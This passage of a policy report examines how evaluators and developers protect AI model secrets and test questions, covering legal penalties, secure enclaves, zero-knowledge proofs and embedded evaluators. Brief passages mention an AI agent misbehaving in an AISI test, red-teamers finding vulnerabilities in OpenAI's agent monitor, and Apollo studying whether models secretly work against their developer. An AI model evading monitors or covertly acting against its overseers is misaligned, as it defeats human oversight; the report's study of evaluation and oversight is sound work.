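The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose, without legal authority, confidential business information learned on the job. It covers trade secrets and "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", which should include the way a company built its model. Offenders lose their jobs and can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year. Prosecutors don't have to prove the official wanted money or meant to harm the company. They seldom use the law. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a research centre at Syracuse University, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026.

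The wording of § 1905 leaves gaps. It covers federal officers and employees, but a contractor working in CAISI's offices is neither. It also covers company staff assigned to an agency under one federal exchange programme, but it doesn't mention other kinds of secondment. Read literally, it doesn't cover officials who reveal a secret after leaving CAISI, because it applies to a person who discloses a secret while "being" an official, whereas the clause on company staff covers anyone who "is or was" on assignment.

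The laws on classified information carry heavier penalties. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) explains that no single statute punishes every leak of this kind. Some provisions, including § 1924 on removing classified documents, apply only to people with authorised access, while the main sections of the Espionage Act apply to everyone. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American law, lists maximum penalties of five years in prison under § 1924, ten years for unlawfully disclosing defence information, and death for delivering it to a foreign government.

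These laws seldom protect a developer, because a company's design doesn't become classified when an official learns it. The Espionage Act covers information "relating to the national defense", and a prosecutor must show that disclosing it could damage the United States or help a foreign government. A test result showing that a model can break into military networks would probably qualify, but the number of layers in the model probably wouldn't. Criminal law can therefore protect the state's test questions more strongly than the secrets of the company it is testing.

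The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions bind everyone. Section 1832 sets a maximum of ten years for stealing a trade secret, but only if the thief intends to economically benefit someone other than the owner and knows or intends that the theft will harm the owner. Section 1831 raises the maximum to 15 years and a $5 million fine if the thief knows the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors can often add charges such as computer fraud and wire fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014). Congress widened § 1832 in 2012, after a court held that it didn't cover code a company used to run its own transactions. That change should help developers whose secrets concern an unreleased model.

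The same provisions exempt otherwise lawful activity by a government body. If the NSA tested a model, learned a new method of attack and used it in its own operations, nobody would have leaked anything, and the exemption could protect the agency. The developer might do better to seek compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government can owe a company money for using trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential.

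### Offences in the United Kingdom

The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers civil servants, including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a directorate of a government department. Unlike the American § 1905, the Act also covers government contractors, so a private evaluator hired by AISI would be subject to it.

But the Act protects information about security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime, and has no category for commercial secrets. A leaked jailbreak could qualify as information about crime, since the Act covers disclosures that result in an offence or are likely to. Confidential information from a foreign government falls under international relations, so the Act would protect any test questions that CAISI shared with AISI, but not an American company's model architecture.

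Prosecutors have to show that a leak about defence or international relations was damaging or likely to be. The rule is stricter for members of the intelligence services and for others whom a minister has formally notified. They commit an offence by disclosing any information about security or intelligence that they hold through their work, even if the disclosure does no damage.

The maximum sentence for a leak is two years. An official who fails to take reasonable care of a protected document can get three months. Most prosecutions need the Attorney General's consent, and Guernsey Press (2019) put the number of prosecutions at less than one a year. A media law text from Oxford University Press says a leaker will almost certainly lose their job anyway. The same text says prosecutors dropped charges against Derek Pasquill, a Foreign Office official accused of leaking documents to the press,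 shortly before his trial in 2008.

The *National Security Act 2023* applies to officials and private citizens. It allows up to 14 years in prison for obtaining or disclosing a trade secret without authority, and up to life for doing the same with information restricted to protect the country's safety or interests. Both offences require a link to a foreign power.

An AISI employee who sold a model's design to a British competitor might not break either Act, and English law has no general crime of stealing a trade secret. Prosecutors could try charging the employee with unauthorised use of computers or with misconduct in public office, a common-law offence they have used against officials who sold information to newspapers.

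### Duties without fixed penalties in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, and others involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. Article 339 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) forbids EU officials from revealing professional secrets, even after they leave their posts. The Commission has extended both duties to the outside experts it appoints to test models.

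Neither article sets a penalty. The Commission can discipline or dismiss an official, but a criminal case would depend on national law, which varies. A developer could also sue the EU for damages, as Stanley Adams did. Adams, an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about the company's illegal practices in the 1970s. The Commission passed on copies that allowed the company to identify him, and a Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission, rather than the officials responsible, to pay for half the damage, since Adams had been careless too.

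Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Because officials cannot leak data that the Commission never collected, these limits may protect developers more than harsher penalties would.

### One leak under both regimes

Suppose an evaluator learns how an unreleased American model divides its work among specialised sub-networks, and writes the design on a single page. She could work for CAISI, AISI or a private evaluator in either country. The table shows the main offences.

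| What she does with the page | Maximum for officials only | Maximum for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Sells it to a competitor (US) | 1 year and loss of office, § 1905 | 10 years, § 1832 |
| Sells it to a competitor (UK) | Possibly misconduct in public office | No specific trade-secret offence |
| Gives it to a journalist as a warning (US) | 1 year and loss of office, § 1905 | Probably none under § 1832 |
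| Gives it to a journalist as a warning (UK) | 2 years, if the Official Secrets Act covers the contents | No specific trade-secret offence |
| Passes it to a foreign intelligence service (US) | 1 year and loss of office, § 1905 | 15 years, § 1831 |
| Passes it to a foreign intelligence service (UK) | 2 years, if the Official Secrets Act covers the contents | 14 years, National Security Act |

(In Britain, "officials" includes government contractors.)

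The developer can also sue a private evaluator for breach of contract, but many evaluators are too small to pay for the damage a leak could cause. If a leak cost the developer $200 million and the evaluator had $30 million in assets and insurance, the developer would recover at most 15% of its loss. The employee who leaked would lose most of her career, and a private employer can act quickly. In 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They had reportedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation (Information Age, *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data*).

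Being a public employee makes the most difference to an American evaluator who discloses trade secrets to a journalist. Section 1832 probably wouldn't apply to her because she isn't trying to benefit anybody economically, but if she is a public employee, § 1905 applies whatever her motive. Some disclosures to journalists are in the public interest. American trade-secret law gives immunity to a person who reports a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer.

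### Clearances, secondments and later jobs

A security clearance adds checks that don't depend on a trial. Before an agency grants one, investigators look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Afterwards the agency can keep monitoring the holder and can end their career in classified work by withdrawing the clearance. Private evaluators can get clearances through government contracts but can't issue them.

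Vetting is slow and often excludes foreign citizens, which shrinks an already small pool of specialists. It also misses some spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while selling secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994.

Secondments are a more everyday problem. An engineer on leave from OpenAI might be an excellent tester of an Anthropic model, but would then return to OpenAI knowing a good deal about it. Executive Order 14409 directs the government to hire more cyber specialists through a programme called the US Tech Force, which could bring in people with recent industry experience, but the order sets no penalty for a leak.

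American conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison. The law would keep most people with large shareholdings in a developer from testing its models. It deals poorly with conflicts that arise from knowledge, because an engineer who sells her shares still remembers a competitor's design.

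The EU has fairly strict rules about what officials do after they leave office. Under the European Commission's *Communication to the Commission on the Publication of Information Concerning Occupational Activities* (2022), they must report any job they intend to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions, and senior officials generally may not lobby their former colleagues for 12 months, according to IEU Monitoring. Until three years after an AI Act investigation ends, outside lawyers and experts who read the unredacted file must tell the Commission if they join the accused provider or a competitor.

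The American rules mainly stop former officials from representing a new employer before the government. They wouldn't stop a CAISI tester from joining a developer's research team the following week. If she then suggested a design she had seen at a competitor, the competitor would struggle to prove that she hadn't thought of it herself. A compulsory waiting period would help more than another secrecy offence. It wouldn't need to be very long, since many technical secrets in AI lose their value within a year or two. But the state would have to pay people to wait or accept that fewer would apply.

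### Freedom-of-information requests

A public evaluator holds documents that citizens and competitors can ask to see. A private one usually doesn't have this problem.

The American Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified material. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner no longer has to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer should therefore get that assurance in writing before testing starts. If an agency decides to release the information anyway, the developer can ask a court to stop it.

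Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests, but officials must weigh these exemptions against the public interest in disclosure. A separate exemption covers information whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence. EU law protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

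In practice, a developer's weights and source code are safe from freedom of information requests. A short statement that a model failed a safety test is harder to withhold, particularly in Britain and the EU, where the public interest in disclosure is taken into account. Developers may dislike this, but these requests are one of the few ways the public could learn about a result that both the company and the agency would rather keep quiet.

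### What a dishonest developer risks

The state has a clearer advantage over private evaluators when the developer cheats. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government carries up to five years in prison. The statement need not be under oath, and the law applies even if the company volunteered for the test. A manager who sent CAISI a weakened model and called it the release version would risk prosecution. If the manager told the same lie to a private evaluator, § 1001 normally wouldn't apply, though fraud or contract law might.

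Staying silent is legally safer for a developer than making a false statement. Section 1001 covers concealment by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose before they treat silence as a crime. Evaluators should therefore ask the developer to sign a description of the model, including its version, its safeguards and any differences from the product that customers will get, so that an omission becomes a false statement.

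Britain has no equally broad offence. The Fraud Act 2006 punishes a dishonest false representation with up to ten years in prison, but only if the speaker intends to gain money or property or to cause a loss. A lie told to get a better safety report might meet that test if the report helped sales. In the EU, a misleading answer can bring a fine, and the European Commission can reopen a case it closed based on false information.

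The developer might also misuse the test questions. If an official entrusts a company with protected questions in confidence, a damaging disclosure can be punished under the Official Secrets Act with two years in prison. Failing to return or destroy the questions when officially told to can also be punished, with up to three months for an individual. But the Act covers disclosure and safekeeping, and a developer that trained its next model on the questions would ruin the test, yet might not have disclosed them to anyone. American espionage law has a similar weakness because it is aimed at people who gather, pass on or keep defence information, not at companies that use test questions to improve their scores.

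Evaluators can look for this kind of cheating by writing new questions of equal difficulty. If a model scores 85% on the old set and 60% on the new one, it was probably trained on the old set. They can also plant a few questions with distinctive wrong answers, which a model is unlikely to give unless it was trained on them. To catch a substituted model, they can run the same tests on the public version after launch. Volkswagen's fraud came to light in a similar way, after researchers at West Virginia University tested its cars on the road instead of in a laboratory. The company later paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty in the United States, and a judge sentenced one of its managers, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years in prison.

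A leak by an evaluator is harder to trace. AISI's security team can notice large movements of data, as it did in July 2026 when an AI agent misbehaved (Shivam, 2026, *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*). But someone can memorize a single page of design notes. A developer could give each reader a slightly different document. Two possible wordings in each of eight places give 2^8 = 256 versions, enough to identify which of 256 readers leaked a copied page. The method fails if the leaker paraphrases, and the developer can't vary the technical facts without misleading the evaluators.

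### Certainty or severity

Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concludes that the evidence for a deterrent effect is much stronger for the chance of being caught than for the size of the penalty.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) studied a case in which that chance rose for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. After terrorists bombed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. Car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks compared with unguarded ones, but the police had no noticeable effect one or two blocks away.

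Lee and McCrary studied the effect of severity by following young offenders in Florida as they turned 18 and became subject to much harsher adult sentences. If longer sentences deterred strongly, offending should have dropped sharply at 18. It fell by only about 2%, and their estimates ruled out a fall of 11% or more. However, teenagers may think less about the future than weapons specialists do.

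Much harsher penalties can deter some crime. Helland and Tabarrok (2007) examined California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people with two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. They compared these people with others who had also stood trial twice for serious offences but were convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. The group facing the long sentence had about 17–20% fewer arrests, a small effect for such a severe penalty.

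A Danish tax experiment by Kleven and colleagues (2011) is probably more relevant to evaluators, because its subjects were ordinary people, many with jobs and reputations to lose. The tax authority audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, and later sent randomly selected taxpayers letters warning of an audit. People hardly ever misreported income that employers or banks had also reported. They cheated considerably more on income that only they reported, and the letters made them declare more of it. For evaluators, an access log kept by someone else would serve the same purpose as the reports from employers and banks.

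These findings suggest that raising the penalty for officials would achieve little. If the chance of conviction is 5%, a ten-year maximum sentence amounts to an expected half a year in prison. Adding § 1905's one year raises that to 0.55 years, while doubling the chance of conviction raises it to a full year. The real numbers are unknown and maximum sentences are rare, but longer sentences would be the better choice only if better records were very poor value for money.

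None of the studies looked at people who leak secrets. Such leaks are too rare for a similar experiment, and nobody can count the ones that go undetected. Insiders have more to lose than most car thieves, which should make them easier to deter, but they also know how the monitoring works. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying AI secrets to a personal account in May 2022, and the company didn't notice until late 2023. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. General law eventually punished him severely, but only after he had taken the files.

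The research applies least well to foreign intelligence services, since a spy working from abroad has little to fear from the courts. The insider he recruits does risk prison, and that threat may deter one motivated by money. Detection still hurts the service, because it loses its source and the victim can fix the weakness it exploited. But the service may accept that loss once it has the weights, since the developer can't take back the copy.

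## Trials of private arrangements: contracts, secure hardware and embedded evaluators

Private evaluators usually test a closed model under a confidentiality contract. They send their questions through the developer's API and rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. Since 2024 a few organisations have tried to replace that promise with secure hardware, and by late 2026 they had done so, with some gaps, for one small commercial model. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let private evaluators work inside their companies, where the evaluators can learn far more but depend on the company's cooperation.

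### Contracts and promises not to keep data

In the usual arrangement, the evaluator agrees not to pass on what it learns about the model, and the developer promises "zero logging", meaning that its servers discard the evaluator's questions after answering them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, written for Google by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), states that such promises and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". That may be true, but an evaluator can't check it, because the questions reach the developer's servers as readable text and a server that saves a copy gives the same answers as one that doesn't.

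Test questions can leak even if the developer is honest. They might be preserved in an error log, a backup or a safety filter that saves suspicious requests, such as questions about growing viruses. A team collecting training data could later include them without knowing what they are. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. That study looked at public collections of mathematics problems, so it doesn't show how often private questions leak through an API. It does suggest that developers struggle to keep test questions out of their training data.

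An evaluator that suspects a leak has to prove it before the contract is of any use. Bucknall and colleagues, who defined the mutual privacy problem described earlier, conclude that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

An evaluator also can't be sure which model it is testing, because the developer decides what runs under the name the API returns. The evaluator can repeat its test on the public version after launch, though a short test will reveal only large differences. Suppose the score was 70% before launch and 64% after. On a test of 200 questions, that gap is about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. On 2,000 questions, it is about four standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. Even then, the developer could say it had updated the model, and the evaluator would have exposed its questions a second time.

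A developer can also mislead people without mislabelling anything. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and then published the top scorer. If 27 equally good models had scores with a typical random error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high.

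Evaluators could protect their questions by running the model on their own computers, as they do with open models. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

### How an enclave proves what it ran

A secure enclave lets two parties that don't trust each other use the same computer. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature against certificates the manufacturer publishes, so as long as the numbers stay secret, a correctly signed message must come from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who opened the machine would find only scrambled data.

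To show which program is running, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anybody alters even one character. The chip signs the hashes, and both parties compare them with the ones they expect. Each party also sends a random number for the chip to sign, so that nobody can pass off an old set of hashes as a new one. If everything matches, the parties send in the model and the questions.

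A matching fingerprint is reassuring only if the parties have inspected the program's code, because the chip would produce an equally valid signature for software that sent the questions straight to the developer. An independent expert should also be able to build the program from that code and get the same fingerprint. The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the cloud company would have to collude to break the protection, although a software bug could also break it.

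### The 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic

In 2024, OpenMined ran the first practical test of this kind between two organisations, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test.

Anthropic and AISI each set up a server. Anthropic put GPT-2, a public model that OpenAI released in 2019, on its server as a stand-in for its own secret models. AISI supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. Each side also made a mock version of its material, in the same format but with invented contents. OpenMined provided PySyft, its software for managing requests and approvals, and installed it in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave combined AMD's protected memory with an NVIDIA H100, a processor for running AI models.

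The researcher running the evaluation wrote and tested the code using the mock versions, then submitted it with rules about what it could take in, how it could run and who would get the output. Staff on both sides read the code and the rules, could check the enclave's signed report, and gave their approval. Verification services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA confirmed the signatures. The model and the questions then travelled to the enclave over encrypted connections, the enclave ran the approved code, and the results went to the researcher. The enclave then deleted what remained and shut down.

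*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that running the evaluation took under two hours. The partners themselves report that, with everyone on a call, they wrote, approved and ran it in 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Writing and approving the evaluation therefore took about 96% of the time. The partners give no figure for how long each organisation took beforehand to get permission to take part, which could easily have been longer.

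The trial showed that a government body and a developer could agree on a computation and carry it out this way. Because both the model and the questions were already public, it left open whether either would trust the method with something valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges this limitation.

Anthropic could also read AISI's evaluation code, which can reveal a lot even without the questions, for example if it searches the answers for particular laboratory steps. The researcher, in turn, could see the model's whole design, which was harmless only because GPT-2's design is public.

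Scaling up will be difficult too. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, while frontier models can have more than a trillion and need many processors. The timing of messages between those processors could reveal something about the model's design, which Trask and colleagues list as a problem for further research. Beers and Toner are more optimistic and say that only engineering work remains.

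The trial also involved only questions and answers. An agent test needs tools and often a network connection, and each connection out of the enclave is another route through which weights or questions could leak. Enclaves therefore suit biology question sets better than realistic cyberattack exercises.

### The first trial with real secrets

In August 2026 Google announced the first trial in which both sides had something to keep private. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. Google calls the model "frontier class", which is too strong a description for the light version of a 2025 model that ran on a single H100 in this trial.

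Two evaluators used the enclave. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, brought prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons, cyberattack, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The other was a state evaluator, Singapore's AI safety institute, which tested a commercial model for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

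The new design also lets each side hide parts of its code. Any program consists of small standard operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that reveal nothing about the whole. The parties agree on a list of operations that can't send data out of the enclave, and software checks that the hidden code uses only those. This lets an evaluator keep its methods secret, which AISI could not do in 2024, and lets a developer hide its model's design.

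Google couldn't fully meet this condition because Gemini relied on Google's private operations, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, AVERI could neither inspect all of the code nor check it against the list, but it knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and a Google service verified the enclave's signed report.

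In this trial, Google owned the cloud, verified the report and supplied the model under test. This weakens the usual argument for trusting an enclave, which is that the cloud company has no reason to work against its customer. AVERI didn't have to rely only on Google's promise, since Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware encrypted the data. But Google's announcement states without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and the technical report doesn't fully support this. Running the same test on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would be an obvious improvement.

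Nobody has published an independent attempt to break into this set-up, but an audit of a similar system suggests what one might find. WhatsApp uses AMD and NVIDIA enclaves to run AI features on private messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited this system and found 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The audit led to fixes, which is a good argument for auditing evaluation enclaves before anyone loads a frontier model into one.

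The technical report doesn't give Gemini's scores, so it doesn't show that secret questions produced a different result from ordinary testing. It does say that the people involved found legal agreements and code review to be a bigger obstacle now than the loss of computing speed, which NVIDIA puts at less than 5%.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. It relies on mathematics, while enclaves require trust in whoever made the chip.

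In an AI audit, the company would first publish a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the model's weights that it can't later match to different weights. It would then run the model on a question and return the answer with a proof. The evaluator would check the proof with a short calculation, which would almost certainly fail if the company had used any other weights. The evaluator would learn that the answer came from the committed model, but nothing more about the weights.

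If the company used the same commitment after launch and proved that some of its answers to customers came from the committed model, outsiders could confirm that the released model was the one evaluators had tested. However, the company has to see the evaluator's questions to run the model on them, so this kind of proof doesn't keep the questions secret from the company.

OpenMined's tools include zero-knowledge proofs, according to Beers and Toner, but its trials with AISI and Google relied on enclaves. Zero-knowledge proofs are difficult to use mainly because proving a calculation takes far more computation than doing it. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their zkLLM system could prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, zkLLM would take about 19 hours for a model with a trillion weights, though later systems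 may be faster.

An evaluator could ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers, chosen after the company has committed to all of them. If the company had used a different model for 5% of the answers, the chance of catching it with 100 proofs would be 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. At 15 minutes each, those proofs would take about a day on one machine. For the trillion-weight model they would take about 80 days. A large developer could shorten that by using more machines, which would be expensive but not absurd for a single important evaluation.

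### CAISI's research and the RUSI framework

The US government has taken an interest in these methods but has shown no results. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (27 March 2026) announced joint research on testing AI systems while the data, models or benchmarks stay confidential. The work will use PySyft and should inform voluntary standards. NIST mentions national security as one reason for confidentiality, but its example of a measurement is AI's effect on workers' productivity, so the project may have little to do with weapons tests.

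No findings from the project had appeared in public by early December. The Associated Press reported that the centre had by then stopped publishing its research, so the absence of findings is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Without public findings, though, the agreement shouldn't count as a successful test.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has worked on the rules for outside access rather than the technology. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) start from the complaint that developers restrict access for fear of theft, which prevents evaluators from doing their job properly. They want developers and evaluators to agree on how risky each kind of access is and who should do what to manage that risk.

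Their framework has seven categories of risk. An evaluator, or someone who has broken into its systems, could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its answers, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. People could also expose information by accident, lose control of their passwords or keep access after the job has ended. A matrix rates the severity of each risk under six types of access, from asking the model questions to reaching the computers that run it. The framework proposes technical, procedural and contractual protections and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. Most follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date.

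All of this rests on expert opinion. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier developers and evaluation firms. Google supported the project. The ratings may still be right, but nobody tested whether the protections stop a thief, and the ratings don't measure how often any of these things happens. The framework also excludes government regulators, so it doesn't cover what changes when the evaluator can compel access or send someone to prison.

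Even the shared terms for levels of access are not yet consistent. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three access levels described at the start of this report, but they move a model's raw written reasoning from the first level to the second, and some access to internal activations from the third level to the second. "AL2 access" in a contract could therefore mean two different things.

### Evaluators inside the company

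In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as its employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-November both companies had appointed evaluators, on rather different terms.

Anthropic chose METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, so their access falls short of full white-box access, but they can read internal records and talk to staff. Using Anthropic's computers also reduces the risk of a security failure on the evaluator's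 side, which has happened at private testing firms.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what was removed. These terms give METR more freedom than Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

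Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access but, like METR, can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

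It is too early to judge what embedding adds. METR published reviews of two sections of the August report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it was already reviewing Anthropic's reports before it had an office there. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. To show that embedding adds something, the embedded team will have to find things that a well-briefed outsider would have missed.

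In a three-week project at OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator with only API access could hardly have examined an internal monitoring system.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will each study a different subject. Goodfire will examine the internals of models during training, which outside evaluators have rarely been able to do with a closed model. Depending on the task, the evaluators can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

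Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed one made public. Six people will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company would notice. They will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tough tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether it would show in the model's reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but can't ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

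An awkward rule in the agreement bars Apollo from publishing something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal. This is better than saying nothing, but readers will learn only that an employee said something the company wouldn't endorse.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of what Altman promised. This seems right, because OpenAI gives each evaluator what it needs for an agreed task, whereas an employee can look into something odd in a neighbouring team. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which calls for less than Altman promised.

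Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed over sensitive information in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to evaluators, and employees who are afraid are likely to volunteer less. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

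The same article reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is too favorable to the scheme, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. CNBC points out that no one has settled who will pay for embedded evaluation in the long run.

The evaluation organisations are also small. Early in 2026 Brundage and colleagues put Apollo's staff at about 15 to 20, so unless it has grown, six people working at a single developer would be at least 30% of the organisation. Losing that developer's goodwill would harm Apollo even if the developer paid it nothing.

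### What each arrangement protects against

These arrangements cover different threats, and none of them covers everything.

| Threat | Contract and API | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the test questions | Promise only | Protected, if evaluators can check all the code | Not protected | May find copies in internal systems |
| The developer tests one model and releases another | Retesting may reveal it | Records which model ran, but not which one customers get | Protected, if the release uses the same commitment | May notice from internal records |
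| The evaluator copies the weights | Protected against direct copying | Protected, unless the enclave has a flaw | Protected | Depends on the limits on access |
| The evaluator leaks other company secrets | Penalties, but little to leak | Little to leak | Little to leak | Penalties, and much more to leak |
| The developer has a more dangerous model it hasn't mentioned | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | May find out from staff or records |

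The technical methods work best against precisely defined threats, such as someone copying a file, while an embedded evaluator is more useful against threats that nobody has thought to specify. A developer could use both, with METR's staff reading internal records while an enclave runs a biology test that even the host company can't see.

A state evaluator can use all of these methods. Britain's and Singapore's institutes have tried enclaves, and an enclave could give the European Commission proof, which it currently lacks, that a provider has obeyed an order to stop logging. Officials can also work inside a company, as nuclear inspectors do.

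The state can also add legal compulsion, which the private arrangements lack. In OpenMined's deployments so far, the model's owner could refuse any question it didn't like. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation should require companies to accept important research they would rather decline. Such a law could require a developer to load its model into an enclave at a neutral site, where officials could run a classified test without holding the weights.

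## Running models on government computers: security and computing needs

State evaluators can usually do their work without a government copy of the model. They can send questions through the developer's API without moving the weights, whereas a copy on a government computer gives thieves a second target. A copy is easiest to justify when the test questions are classified, or when officials suspect that the developer would interfere with a test on its own servers. A government can easily afford the hardware to run a model with a trillion weights. Protecting those weights from a rival state's intelligence service is far harder, and American agencies have lost some of their own most sensitive secrets.

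### Four places a model can run

The table shows who could see what if everybody used all the access they had.

| Where the model runs | Weights | Test questions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers, through an API | The developer | The evaluator, and the developer if it keeps logs | The evaluator, though the developer can record the model's answers |
| A secure room at the developer | The developer, and officials working on its machines if it lets them | The evaluator, and the developer if it monitors the machines | Usually both |
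| A commercial cloud under state control | Officials with administrator rights, and possibly the cloud company | The same people | The state, which decides what to tell the developer |
| An isolated or classified government facility | A few cleared officials, and any cleared engineers the developer sends | Cleared staff | Cleared staff; the developer may get only a summary |

API access is the simplest option. The French developer Mistral planned to give state authorities a separate private API for deeper cyber tests of Mistral Large 4, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. It planned this even though it was going to publish the model's weights three weeks later.

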